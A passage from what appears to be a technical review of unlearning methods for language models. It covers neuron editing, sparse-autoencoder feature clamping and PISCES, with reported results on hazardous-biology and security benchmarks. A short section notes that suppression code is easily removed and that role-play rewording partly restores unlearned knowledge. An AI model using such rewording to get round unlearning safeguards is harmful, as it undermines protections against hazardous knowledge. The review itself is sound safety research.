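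In modern models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative. The neuron adds its output vector when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative, so the two signs, called poles, can do different jobs. Erasing the output vector disables both poles. Even if each pole has a single clear job, an editor who wants to remove one job may also remove the other.

Cammarata calls the 90% a rough number that depends on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weaker activations are included. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture to neurons taking on related jobs during training. A neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

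Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others later took measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). For each token, the router in each layer chooses experts with 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the 320 with the strongest activations and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. So the weak responses of a neuron like the *Titanic* one may matter little on average. But the 320 neurons are chosen separately for each token, so the result doesn't mean that the other 3,776 are dispensable or that any particular fact depends on only a few neurons.

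Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons have either one role or one that far outweighs the others, and that AI agents could describe these roles in words. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from silencing it. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. One responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes, which someone removing knowledge of Colorado could easily miss.

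Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could make sense of how the model recalled it.

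One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and also on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. It counts as clean because it adds the same concept each time, but silencing it to remove knowledge of the tool would also weaken the model's knowledge of the Bible.

### Larger models need more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues tested sparsity on a single model. A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models, which are those without separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9%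 to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

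A model needs these neurons for everything it does on a token, including grammar and style, so we can't tell from their number how many carry one fact. Their number does make it less likely that facts in larger models depend on just a few neurons.

The figure of 320 out of 4,096 also excludes an expert that runs on every token and that Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. Including that expert, inneratom-ai calculate that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

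The other objection from inneratom-ai is that an expert neuron may look selective only because the router has already sorted its input. In two mixture-of-experts models, they sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

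Several researchers had already questioned Cammarata's essay before the November measurements came out. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques work on those labs' unpublished architectures, though at least some of the work probably carries over.

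These objections wouldn't matter much to someone editing a model if each fact were stored in its own neuron. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. It is probably the most important question for removing facts.

### Why a clear neuron can be a poor place to cut

A neuron can be easy to interpret and still be a bad target. One reason is that other neurons can carry the same fact. Suppose the model's final score (logit) for "Austin" is 5 higher than for the next most likely answer, and 100 neurons each contribute 0.05 of this gap. Silencing four of them lowers the gap to 4.8, which leaves "Austin" more than 100 times as likely as its nearest rival. Real contributions are less even, and later layers may react to the change, but the example shows how an edit can silence neurons that carry the fact and still hardly affect the answer.

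The other reason is that the neuron has other uses. To remove "Austin" in this example, an editor would have to silence most of the 100 neurons, and many of them might help with other cities, other capitals or Texas in general. Silencing more neurons makes the removal more complete but does more damage. Even the short lists that Dai and colleagues produced, with about four neurons per fact, overlapped. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations.

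Shone and Dunlap's findings suggest that a fact may be a combination of ordinary concepts. The model might recall John the Ripper with neurons for passwords, software and the name John, each with a clear meaning. Deleting any of these neurons would remove a concept that other facts also need. To break only this combination, an editor would do better to change when the neurons become active, or to cut particular weights inside them, than to delete them.

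Editing neurons suits a broad target better than a narrow one. If the aim is to remove everything a model knows about Texas, it doesn't matter that a Texas neuron is involved in hundreds of facts about the state, because all of them should be removed. The editor still has to find the other parts of the model that carry those facts, and check each neuron for a rare second role like the Colorado neuron's. Clear descriptions of the neurons help with that check and don't require training a second model.

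Finding and describing the right neurons doesn't guarantee a better edit. When Lee and colleagues trained 10% of the MLP output vectors to unlearn facts about fictitious authors, a random selection did better than three selections based on scores. Dai and colleagues compared their edits with edits to random neurons, but only for changing facts, and they didn't retrain the edited model to see whether the old answers returned. Clear neurons may be more useful for inspecting edits than for making them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to examine models that other researchers had edited, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

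## Suppressing dictionary features while the model runs

Dictionary features are meant to avoid the main problem with neurons, since a single feature can represent a concept spread across many neurons. An editor can run a sparse autoencoder (SAE) alongside the model and turn down the features for an unwanted subject whenever that subject comes up, without changing any weights. This worked poorly when researchers tried it in 2024. Later versions do much better on standard tests, partly because they are more selective about when they intervene.

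### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on activations saved while a language model reads text. Let $h$ be the activation at one layer. An encoder turns it into a longer list $z$ of feature activations, and a decoder uses that list to rebuild $h$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

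ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $d_j$ is the direction the SAE has learned for feature $j$. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term of the training loss penalises errors in the copy. The second penalises feature activity, so the SAE learns to rebuild each activation from a few features. One SAE in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) has about 16,000 features, of which about 59 are active on a typical token. Researchers label the features after training by looking at the text that activates them, rather than choosing the concepts in advance.

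The copy is never perfect. The difference $h - \hat{h}$, or reconstruction error, contains whatever the dictionary failed to capture, and it matters for how an editor makes a change. If the editor passes $\hat{h}$ on to the next layer, the model loses everything in the error. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, found that this made their models worse on text they wanted to protect even before they had removed any features. The alternative is to keep the original activation and add only the change:

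$$h' = h + \sum_j (z'_j - z_j)\, d_j$$

where $z'_j$ is the feature's new value. This does less damage, but any part of the target concept that sits in the error passes through untouched.

### Choosing features and turning them down

Researchers usually choose features by comparing how active they are on forget and retain data. Farrell and colleagues counted how often each feature was active on papers related to bioweapons and on Wikipedia text. They discarded features that were active on more than a set share of the Wikipedia tokens, such as 1%, and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the papers. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, compared squared activations instead, which gives more weight to strong activations. They also tried picking 20 features without forget or retain data, by searching published feature descriptions for "Biology".

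The editor then chooses new values for these features. If a feature has an activation of 4, setting it to zero subtracts $4d_j$ from the residual stream. Clamping it to −20 subtracts $24d_j$, and so does multiplying it by −5. The last two differ when the feature is weakly active. At an activation of 0.1, clamping still subtracts $20.1d_j$, while multiplying by −5 subtracts $0.6d_j$. Clamping therefore changes the residual stream almost as much for a faint, possibly accidental response as for a strong one. Farrell and colleagues nevertheless found that clamping had fewer side effects than multiplying for a similar amount of unlearning, especially when they changed several features.

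A feature that is active on a subject doesn't necessarily affect what the model writes about it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features in two Gemma 2 models on how well they matched the input and how strongly they promoted related words in the output. Few features scored highly on both. Features in the first half of the model mostly detected input, and those in the last third mostly affected output. Amplifying a layer 8 feature that was active on "primary" had no useful effect, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school". The experiments amplified concepts rather than removing them, but they suggest that choosing features by activity will often select ones that detect a subject with little effect on the output.

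### Why zeroing failed and negative values worked

Farrell and colleagues tested unlearning on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To rule out lucky guesses, they used only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. This left 172 of the 1,273 questions for gemma-2b-it.

In their first example, they used a feature at layer 9 that responds to evolution, mutations and natural selection. The question was why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people, and the right answer was A. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave A a probability above 99%. The probability of A began to fall when they clamped the feature to between −10 and −15, and at about −20 the model gave C a probability above 99%. Accuracy on unrelated questions didn't fall, even at −30.

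Zeroing probably failed partly because other features also carried the concept. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, that zeroing removes a concept's influence only if the editor has found every feature that represents it. A large push on a few of those features can change the answer even if the editor has missed the others.

Clamping a feature to a negative value therefore does more than delete it. If the feature's activation is 4 and we clamp it to −20, the activation changes by 24. The first 4 removes the feature, and the other 20 adds a strong signal in the opposite direction, which the model would rarely or never produce by itself. The result on the bat question is consistent with this, because we wouldn't expect a model that had only lost the knowledge to give C a probability of 99%.

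Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the push mattered. They kept the encoder, so the edit switched on at the same tokens, but pushed along the direction of a randomly chosen feature. In gemma-2-2b-it, this produced much less unlearning and more damage. In gemma-2b-it, it worked as well as the original edit, which suggests that the features there served mainly to detect biology and that almost any large disturbance would have worked.

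Farrell and colleagues clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at layer 3 of gemma-2-2b-it. These edits could unlearn as much as RMU, but they reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did. They did less harm than RMU to the model's prediction of ordinary web text. The team concluded that either SAEs or the interventions would have to improve a great deal before the approach could compete.

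### Intervening only when the subject comes up

Much of the later progress came from intervening less often. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, raised the activation threshold for switching on the clamp. Their Refusal Clamp uses ten biology features only as detectors. If any of them passes the threshold, the edit sets a single different feature, labelled as related to refusal, to −500.

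On gemma-2-2b, Refusal Clamp cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 58.6% to 27.2%, compared with 31.5% for RMU. But it also cut accuracy on a selection of general subjects from 57.1% to 53.5%, while RMU did not lower it. Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two results in one score, on which Refusal Clamp narrowly beats RMU, 0.823 to 0.807. They acknowledge that the comparison may slightly favour their method, because they chose its features by contrasting hazardous biology with harmless biology but trained RMU to preserve the model's behaviour only on Wikipedia text.

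It is also odd that pushing a model away from refusal stops it from answering questions about bioweapons. If the feature is labeled correctly, the edit works by disrupting the model whenever biology comes up, much as RMU does, and the feature's meaning has little to do with it.

Muhamed and colleagues make the decision once for the whole input. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), calculates the share of tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active:

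$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{tokens with an active forget feature}}{\text{all tokens in } x}$$

DSG clamps the features only if $\rho(x)$ exceeds its value on 95% of the retain texts. A history question that mentions a virus once would probably stay below this threshold, whereas Farrell and colleagues' method would intervene at that word.

Muhamed and colleagues tested gemma-2-2b-it on 522 WMDP-Bio questions that it had answered correctly in every ordering of the answer choices, and compared methods at settings that kept at least 99% of its accuracy on other subjects. DSG reduced accuracy on the WMDP-Bio questions from 100% to 29.6%, RMU to 50.0%, and Farrell and colleagues' method to 59.2%. Without the check on the whole input, strong clamps lowered accuracy on general questions, so the check seems to account for much of the improvement.

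DSG was less thorough on a model trained on the Harry Potter books. The model's score for knowledge of the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, but its score for reciting them word for word fell only from 15.8 to 8.7. Its score on the retain set, a fan wiki about the same books, rose slightly.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, leave the model's features unchanged. Their method, ARIA, trains a linear classifier on SAE features to recognise forbidden subjects as the model writes, and replaces the answer with "I don't know" when it detects one. They prove that average leakage is at most the classifier's miss rate multiplied by the worst possible leak, and that average harm to other answers is limited in the same way by its false-alarm rate.

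With ARIA, two small models scored 0% on hazardous computer security questions and lost 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points of general accuracy. The 0% score is below chance because ARIA makes the models answer "I don't know", which is never one of the options. The score therefore reflects the detector more than the models' knowledge. On TOFU, the set of questions about fictitious authors, ARIA scored lowest of all the methods for resembling a model that had never learned about those authors. Such a model would usually guess instead of answering "I don't know".

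Li, Duan and colleagues traced several of the detector's false alarms to features for the style of an answer. One was active on openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget set but had nothing to do with computer security. Comparing the forget and retain data finds any difference between them, including format.

### Which layer to use

Most of these studies chose a layer without testing many others. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, compared layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23. They call the model gemma-2b-it but give it 26 layers, so it was presumably gemma-2-2b-it, which they used elsewhere. At each layer they steered with the top 10, 50 and 100 features and measured accuracy on hazardous computer security questions. Steering at layer 3 lowered accuracy the most, and the effect shrank steadily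 in deeper layers.

The sweep measured only forgetting, however. A push at layer 3 disturbs every later layer, so it could lower accuracy on almost anything. Their main comparison, which used a single layer 3 feature for cyber threats, shows how serious this can be:

| Method | Hazardous security questions | General knowledge (MMLU) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
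| Original model | 37.6% | 56.8% | 49.2% | 43.8% |
| SAE steering, strength −200 | 29.9% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SAE steering, strength −500 | 27.1% | 25.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| SSPU | 23.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 42.1% |

At strength −500, steering made the model forget exactly as much as RMU did, but it also destroyed the model's other abilities. This result is worse than those for conditional clamping, probably because Wang and colleagues' steering formula adds the same vector whether or not the feature is active.

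Their own method, SSPU, uses the dictionary to guide training and needs no SAE once training is over. It modifies RMU in two ways. First, it projects RMU's random vector $r$ onto the space spanned by the features that are least active on hazardous text:

$$c = \gamma \, \frac{U_\perp U_\perp^{\top} r}{\lVert U_\perp U_\perp^{\top} r \rVert}$$

The columns of $U_\perp$ are perpendicular directions that span this space, and $\gamma$ sets the length of the target $c$. SSPU also penalises weight changes that lie outside the space spanned by the most active features. Wang and colleagues describe the two spaces as perpendicular, but they build each one separately, and the procedure does not guarantee that the two are perpendicular.

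SSPU did better than RMU on three of the four tests. The differences are small, and 23.9% is about what a model would score by guessing, so the table can't show how much knowledge either model still has.

### Concepts that the dictionary splits or misses

An SAE learns features that let it reconstruct activations using only a few features at a time, and these may not match the concept an editor wants to remove. A larger dictionary may split one concept into several similar features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting only the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice for steering, and that adding similar features can help.

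Sparsity can also leave gaps in a feature, a problem called feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for viruses and another for Ebola. The sparsity penalty is higher when both are active on the word "Ebola" than when only one is, so training may produce a virus feature that is active on every virus except Ebola and an Ebola feature that represents both meanings. An editor who clamps the virus feature would then miss Ebola. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might be active on 95% of such words but inactive on an arbitrary 5%.

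Narrow targets may get no feature of their own. Zehavi and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which an activation is a sum of uncorrelated concepts. Let $E_j$ be the average squared length, or energy, of concept $j$, and $C_j$ the share of it that the SAE captures. The reconstruction loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j E_j (1 - C_j)$$

If a common concept has 300 times the energy of a rare one, capturing the same small extra share of it reduces the loss by 300 times as much. Training will therefore favour general patterns, such as question format, over facts about a single author. In one layer of a small Qwen model fine-tuned on TOFU, Zehavi and colleagues report that the three largest directions in ordinary text had about 329 times the energy of the three largest left in the forget text once those ordinary directions were removed. Removing the ordinary directions first makes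 some gap likely, but this gap was far larger than the one they found when they split the same data at random.

### Training features for the target

Their method, SCALPEL, trains a new SAE to find features specific to each author. They rewrite the facts about an author in many forms, such as biographies and quiz questions, and add a contrastive term to the loss:

$$-\log \frac{A^+}{A^+ + A^-}$$

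$A^+$ is large when a token's feature activations resemble those of other tokens about the same author, and $A^-$ is large when they resemble those of text the editor wants to keep. The loss therefore favours features that are active however the facts are worded and inactive elsewhere. SCALPEL also divides the dictionary into one part for shared patterns and another for the targets, and edits only the second.

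Zehavi and colleagues measured selectivity by dividing a feature's average activation on an author by its average on other text. For the top five features per author, this ratio averaged about 1.9 in a standard SAE, 4.0 with the contrastive term and 24.5 with the divided dictionary.

They then compared the methods on three small models. The margins below are the best each method reached during tuning. Each margin is the average probability of correct answers about other authors minus the probability of correct answers about forgotten authors, so higher is better. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

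| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| SAE with contrastive term | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| SCALPEL (divided dictionary) | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| Gradient difference | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.527 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

With contrastive training, a method that had barely worked matched RMU and gradient difference but didn't clearly beat them. Dividing the dictionary made features six times as selective but didn't improve the margin. The selectivity score ignores which way a feature's direction points, which Zehavi and colleagues suggest is why features with similar scores can have different effects.

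SCALPEL also loses one of the main advantages of SAEs, that a single public dictionary can serve many requests, because it needs the facts about each person in advance and a new round of training. Several authors shared features, so removing one author could affect another.

### Whether a larger dictionary helps

An SAE with more features might separate the target from everything else without special training. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) trained SAEs with 4,000 to 64,000 features at every layer of four models that had learned about the authors in TOFU. They ranked features by mean activation on the target author minus mean activation on other authors, and suppressed the top 50 to 500. The highest-ranked feature kept about 2% of its activation and the lowest-ranked kept all of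 it, so no feature went below zero.

Selectivity here is the rise in the model's loss on forget text divided by the rise on retain text. A value of 1 means the edit raised both losses equally. Overlap is the share of active features that respond to both kinds of text.

| Model | Selectivity, 4,000 to 64,000 features | Overlap, 4,000 to 64,000 features | Rise in perplexity on retain text, 4,000 to 64,000 features |
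|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 to 2.03 | 0.96 to 0.96 | 42.1 to 10.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 to 3.48 | 0.90 to 0.81 | 7.0 to 1.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 to 5.52 | 0.90 to 0.80 | 12.7 to 21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 to 6.06 | 0.94 to 0.33 | 3.0 to 23.8 |

Larger dictionaries made edits more selective in the two larger models, and in Llama the overlap also fell sharply. In Llama, the edit with the 64,000-feature dictionary was more selective than the edit with the 4,000-feature one, but it raised perplexity on retain text eight times as much because it was much stronger overall. The gain for GPT-2 Medium disappears when Hatua and colleagues calculate the selectivity ratio from median perplexities instead. They found no consistent pattern across layers, so the advantage of layer 3 in Wang and colleagues' sweep may not apply to other models.

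These edits had large effects without negative values, which seems to contradict Farrell and colleagues. Suppressing hundreds of features instead of one could explain the difference, and so could reconstruction error. Hatua and colleagues replaced each activation with the SAE's copy, and they had trained the SAEs only on text about retained authors. The copies were probably less accurate on text about the forgotten authors, which would raise the loss on that text even if no feature had changed. The selectivity figures don't separate this effect from the effect of suppressing features.

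### When the added code comes out

Like any run-time intervention, a clamp stops working when someone removes the added code, and Khoriaty and colleagues call removing it trivial for anyone with the weights. An editor also can't simply copy a conditional clamp into the existing weights, because it depends on an encoder that the original model doesn't have.

The knowledge can also return while the suppression code is running. When Wang and colleagues reworded the computer security questions as role-play, short stories and hypothetical scenarios, the steered model's accuracy rose from 29.9% to between 33% and 42%. The unedited model had scored 37.6% on the original wording, so some of these prompts may have undone the edit completely.

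A company that lets customers fine-tune its model can keep the clamp in place. Muhamed and colleagues simulated this by training gemma-2-2b-it for ten passes on the WMDP-Bio test questions and applying DSG afterwards. Accuracy rose gradually with each pass, but more slowly than it did for a model edited with RMU. Applying DSG to the RMU model kept accuracy near 25% throughout.

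## Removing dictionary features from the weights

Clamping a feature only works while the SAE is attached, so a lasting edit has to change the model's weights. The two main methods are PISCES (Gur-Arieh et al.), which directly edits the output vectors of MLP neurons, and CRISP, which fine-tunes the model until the chosen features have low activations on text about the unwanted concept.

### How PISCES rewrites an output vector

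PISCES depends on the fact that an MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors, $\sum_i a_i v_i$. If an SAE can break that sum into features, it should also be able to break down each $v_i$. This use doesn't perfectly match the SAE's training, which used only sums over thousands of neurons, not individual output vectors.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues first looked for the concept's features, choosing them by the words they promote rather than the text that activates them. For the concept "Culture of Greece", they picked the tokens "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens", and software added closely related tokens such as "Athenian" and "Griechenland". They then took the dot product of each feature's direction with every word's vector, and shortlisted features whose highest- or lowest-scoring words included more than four tokens from the list. A person checked the shortlist, usually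 in under a minute. One rejected feature promoted "Italians", "Spaniards" and "Egyptians" as well as "Greece". Finally, they dropped any feature whose removal clearly hurt the model's general knowledge.

Choosing features this way avoids those that detect a subject without affecting what the model writes about it. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the word test is less reliable in early layers, where many models assemble facts about a subject.

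The second step is to choose which neurons to edit. The SAE's encoder gives each output vector $v_i$ a score $m_f^i$ for how strongly it contains feature $f$. Let $\hat{m}_f$ be the highest score of any neuron in the layer. PISCES selects the neurons for which

$$m_f^i \ge \tau \, \hat{m}_f$$

where the editor sets $\tau$ between 0 and 1. A low $\tau$ reaches more of the neurons that carry the concept, but it also means rebuilding more vectors and accumulating more reconstruction error.

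In the last step, PISCES replaces the score $m_f^i$ with $-\mu \, \hat{m}_f$, where $\mu$ sets the strength of the edit. The SAE's decoder turns the edited scores back into a vector, which replaces $v_i$ in the model. The edited model then runs without the SAE.

In the earlier invented example, two neurons had the output vectors $v_1 = 0.8b + 0.6c$ and $v_2 = 0.5b + 0.9d$, where $b$, $c$ and $d$ stand for basketball, Ohio and jazz. Silencing the first neuron removes Ohio as well as basketball, while removing only its basketball feature leaves $0.6c$.

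Now suppose an editor runs PISCES with $\tau = 0.7$ and $\mu = 4$, the weakest strength that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried. The highest basketball score is 0.8, so the cutoff is 0.56 and only the first neuron qualifies. Its basketball score becomes $-4 \times 0.8 = -3.2$, and its output vector becomes $-3.2b + 0.6c$. LeBron James's name gives the neurons activations of 2 and 1, so the layer now adds

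$$2(-3.2b + 0.6c) + (0.5b + 0.9d) = -5.9b + 1.2c + 0.9d$$

Setting the score to zero would have left $0.5b$ from the second neuron. The negative value more than cancels that remainder, much as a negative clamp makes up for features the editor missed. Because the second neuron still contains basketball, PISCES combines removal with suppression. The edit also applies whenever the first neuron is active, so if a passage about Ohio activates it, the layer will suppress basketball there too.

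PISCES also has to account for neurons whose activations can be negative. If the first neuron had an activation of −2 on basketball text, an output of $-3.2b$ would add $6.4b$ and strengthen the concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore run the forget set through the model, find the more common sign of each neuron's activation, and reverse the edit if that sign is negative. Each neuron's edit is then the same for all text, so it strengthens the concept whenever the activation has the other sign.

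### Results on eleven concepts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, ancient Rome, guns and uranium, from Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-it. They asked 50 open-ended questions about each concept, plus questions about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. For the relearning test, they trained each edited model on text about the removed concept, leaving out sentences that might contain the answers.

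They compared PISCES with four other methods, trying 100 settings of each method for every concept and model. ELM, from *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, trains a low-rank update so that the model's predictions about a concept resemble those for a harmless alternative. MEMIT and AlphaEdit rewrite individual facts in the MLP weights. All the figures are percentages of the unedited model's score:

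| Method | Gemma: target concept | Gemma: similar subjects | Gemma: target after relearning | Llama: target concept | Llama: similar subjects | Llama: target after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1% | 38.0% | 52.1% | 24.5% | 58.7% | 100.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5% | 40.1% | 79.5% | 73.6% | 77.2% | 102.3% |
| ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 85.4% | 21.2% | 71.1% | 103.1% |
| RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 79.4% | 8.3% | 86.7% | 93.2% |
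| PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 51.5% | 7.7% | 87.6% | 65.4% |

PISCES has the best figure in every column, but some of its leads are too small to matter. On Llama, it did about as well as RMU on everything except the relearning test, where it did better. On Gemma, ELM removed nearly as much of the target knowledge as PISCES but did far more damage to knowledge of similar subjects. PISCES also kept the most general knowledge on Gemma, with 97.2% of the original MMLU score, compared with 92.3% for RMU, 89.3% for ELM, and about 57% each for MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

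The relearning results are the best evidence for PISCES. On Llama, further training restored models edited with the other methods to between 93% and 103% of the original score. With PISCES, the score rose from 7.7% to 65.4%, so most of the knowledge was still recoverable, even though the training text was meant to leave out the answers.

MEMIT matched PISCES on relearning in Gemma, but the MEMIT model had kept only 38% of its accuracy on similar subjects and about half its score for following instructions coherently. A model with that much damage may do badly after relearning because it has trouble answering questions of any kind, so its relearning score isn't evidence of a precise removal. Relearning scores are only meaningful alongside specificity scores.

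The edited Gemma model often gave a fluent wrong answer. It said Draco Malfoy's father was Lionel instead of Lucius, and answered a question about the hole on a golf course by describing the pocket of a pool table. The RMU model tended to call questions riddles or plays on words. Plausible wrong answers are closer to what we would expect from a model that never learned the subject, but they could mislead a user who doesn't know about the edit.

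PISCES looks weaker when the question format changes, so it doesn't meet the format standard. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, which shares two authors with the PISCES paper, left PISCES out of its main comparison because PISCES removed too little on multiple-choice questions. The paper attributes this to PISCES's focus on suppressing what the model writes in open-ended answers. Barez and colleagues say PISCES reduces accuracy to near chance, but that is at best true of open-ended questions.

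A practical advantage of PISCES is that it takes less computation than RMU if the SAEs are already trained. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that removing ten concepts from Gemma takes about $5 \times 10^{14}$ arithmetic operations with PISCES and $2.8 \times 10^{16}$ with RMU. The estimate excludes training the SAEs, which takes much more computation. Of the remaining steps in PISCES, projecting the features onto the vocabulary takes the most computation, but an editor only has to do it once per model.

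### When the dictionary has no suitable feature

PISCES can only remove concepts that the SAE has captured. To measure how much this limitation matters, Gur-Arieh and colleagues judged whether each selected feature represented the target concept or something else, such as sports in general when the target was baseball. In the table below, alignment is the share of features that matched the target. The last four columns are again shares of the original Gemma scores.

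| Concept | Features | Alignment | Target concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Target after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Rome | 4 | 0.50 | 2.7% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 40.5% |
| Harry Potter | 5 | 1.00 | 4.5% | 78.5% | 97.3% | 31.8% |
| Pornography | 5 | 0.00 | 40.0% | 95.6% | 99.8% | 53.3% |
| Republic of Ireland | 6 | 1.00 | 10.7% | 88.6% | 98.9% | 67.8% |
| Uranium | 7 | 0.00 | 36.8% | 91.8% | 100.0% | 42.1% |
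| Culture of Greece | 8 | 1.00 | 27.2% | 88.3% | 101.2% | 68.1% |
| Gambling | 8 | 1.00 | 10.0% | 88.8% | 92.0% | 26.6% |
| Golf | 9 | 1.00 | 3.8% | 85.3% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Baseball | 13 | 1.00 | 13.6% | 94.4% | 99.8% | 77.2% |
| Cannabis | 13 | 0.85 | 20.5% | 62.5% | 96.0% | 29.4% |
| Guns | 17 | 1.00 | 8.0% | 64.5% | 84.9% | 52.0% |

Better alignment correlated with lower accuracy on the target concept (−0.72), but this was almost entirely due to two concepts, pornography and uranium. The other nine showed no such correlation, though seven of them had perfect alignment, so alignment varied little among them.

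The method can go wrong when the dictionary has no feature for the concept being removed, as happened with uranium. The closest features promoted words such as "nuclear", "nukes" and "radioactive", and after they were removed, the model kept more than a third of its accuracy on uranium. A stronger edit might have removed more, but it would probably also have damaged what the model knew about other nuclear subjects.

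A larger dictionary might include a uranium feature. Hatua and colleagues took the 2,048 features that best distinguished forget text from retain text in GPT-2 Medium and measured the overlap between those active on each kind of text. The overlap fell from 97% with a dictionary of 4,000 features to 46% with one of 64,000. Part of that fall may come from the cutoff, since 2,048 features are half of the smaller dictionary and about 3% of the larger one. In GPT-2 Small, the overlap rose with the larger dictionary.

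Models tended to lose more general knowledge when the removed concept had more features, with a correlation of −0.64 between the number of features and the MMLU score. Most of this correlation comes from guns, the concept with the most features and the lowest MMLU score, and without it the correlation is about −0.17. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the likely cause of the trend is accumulated reconstruction error. An editor can avoid this error by subtracting the unwanted feature from the original vector, as can also be done at run time. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* edits token embeddings this way.

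Good features also didn't guarantee lasting removal. Golf and baseball had perfect alignment and low accuracy after the edit, but relearning raised accuracy on both to about 77%, higher than on any other concept. The dictionary can find directions that control the answer while missing other parts of the model that help restore it. PISCES edits only MLP output vectors, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues name attention heads as one place where knowledge may remain. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* found that editing input vectors alone tended to unlearn more than editing output vectors alone, though it found features differently from PISCES.

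### How CRISP trains features to stay quiet

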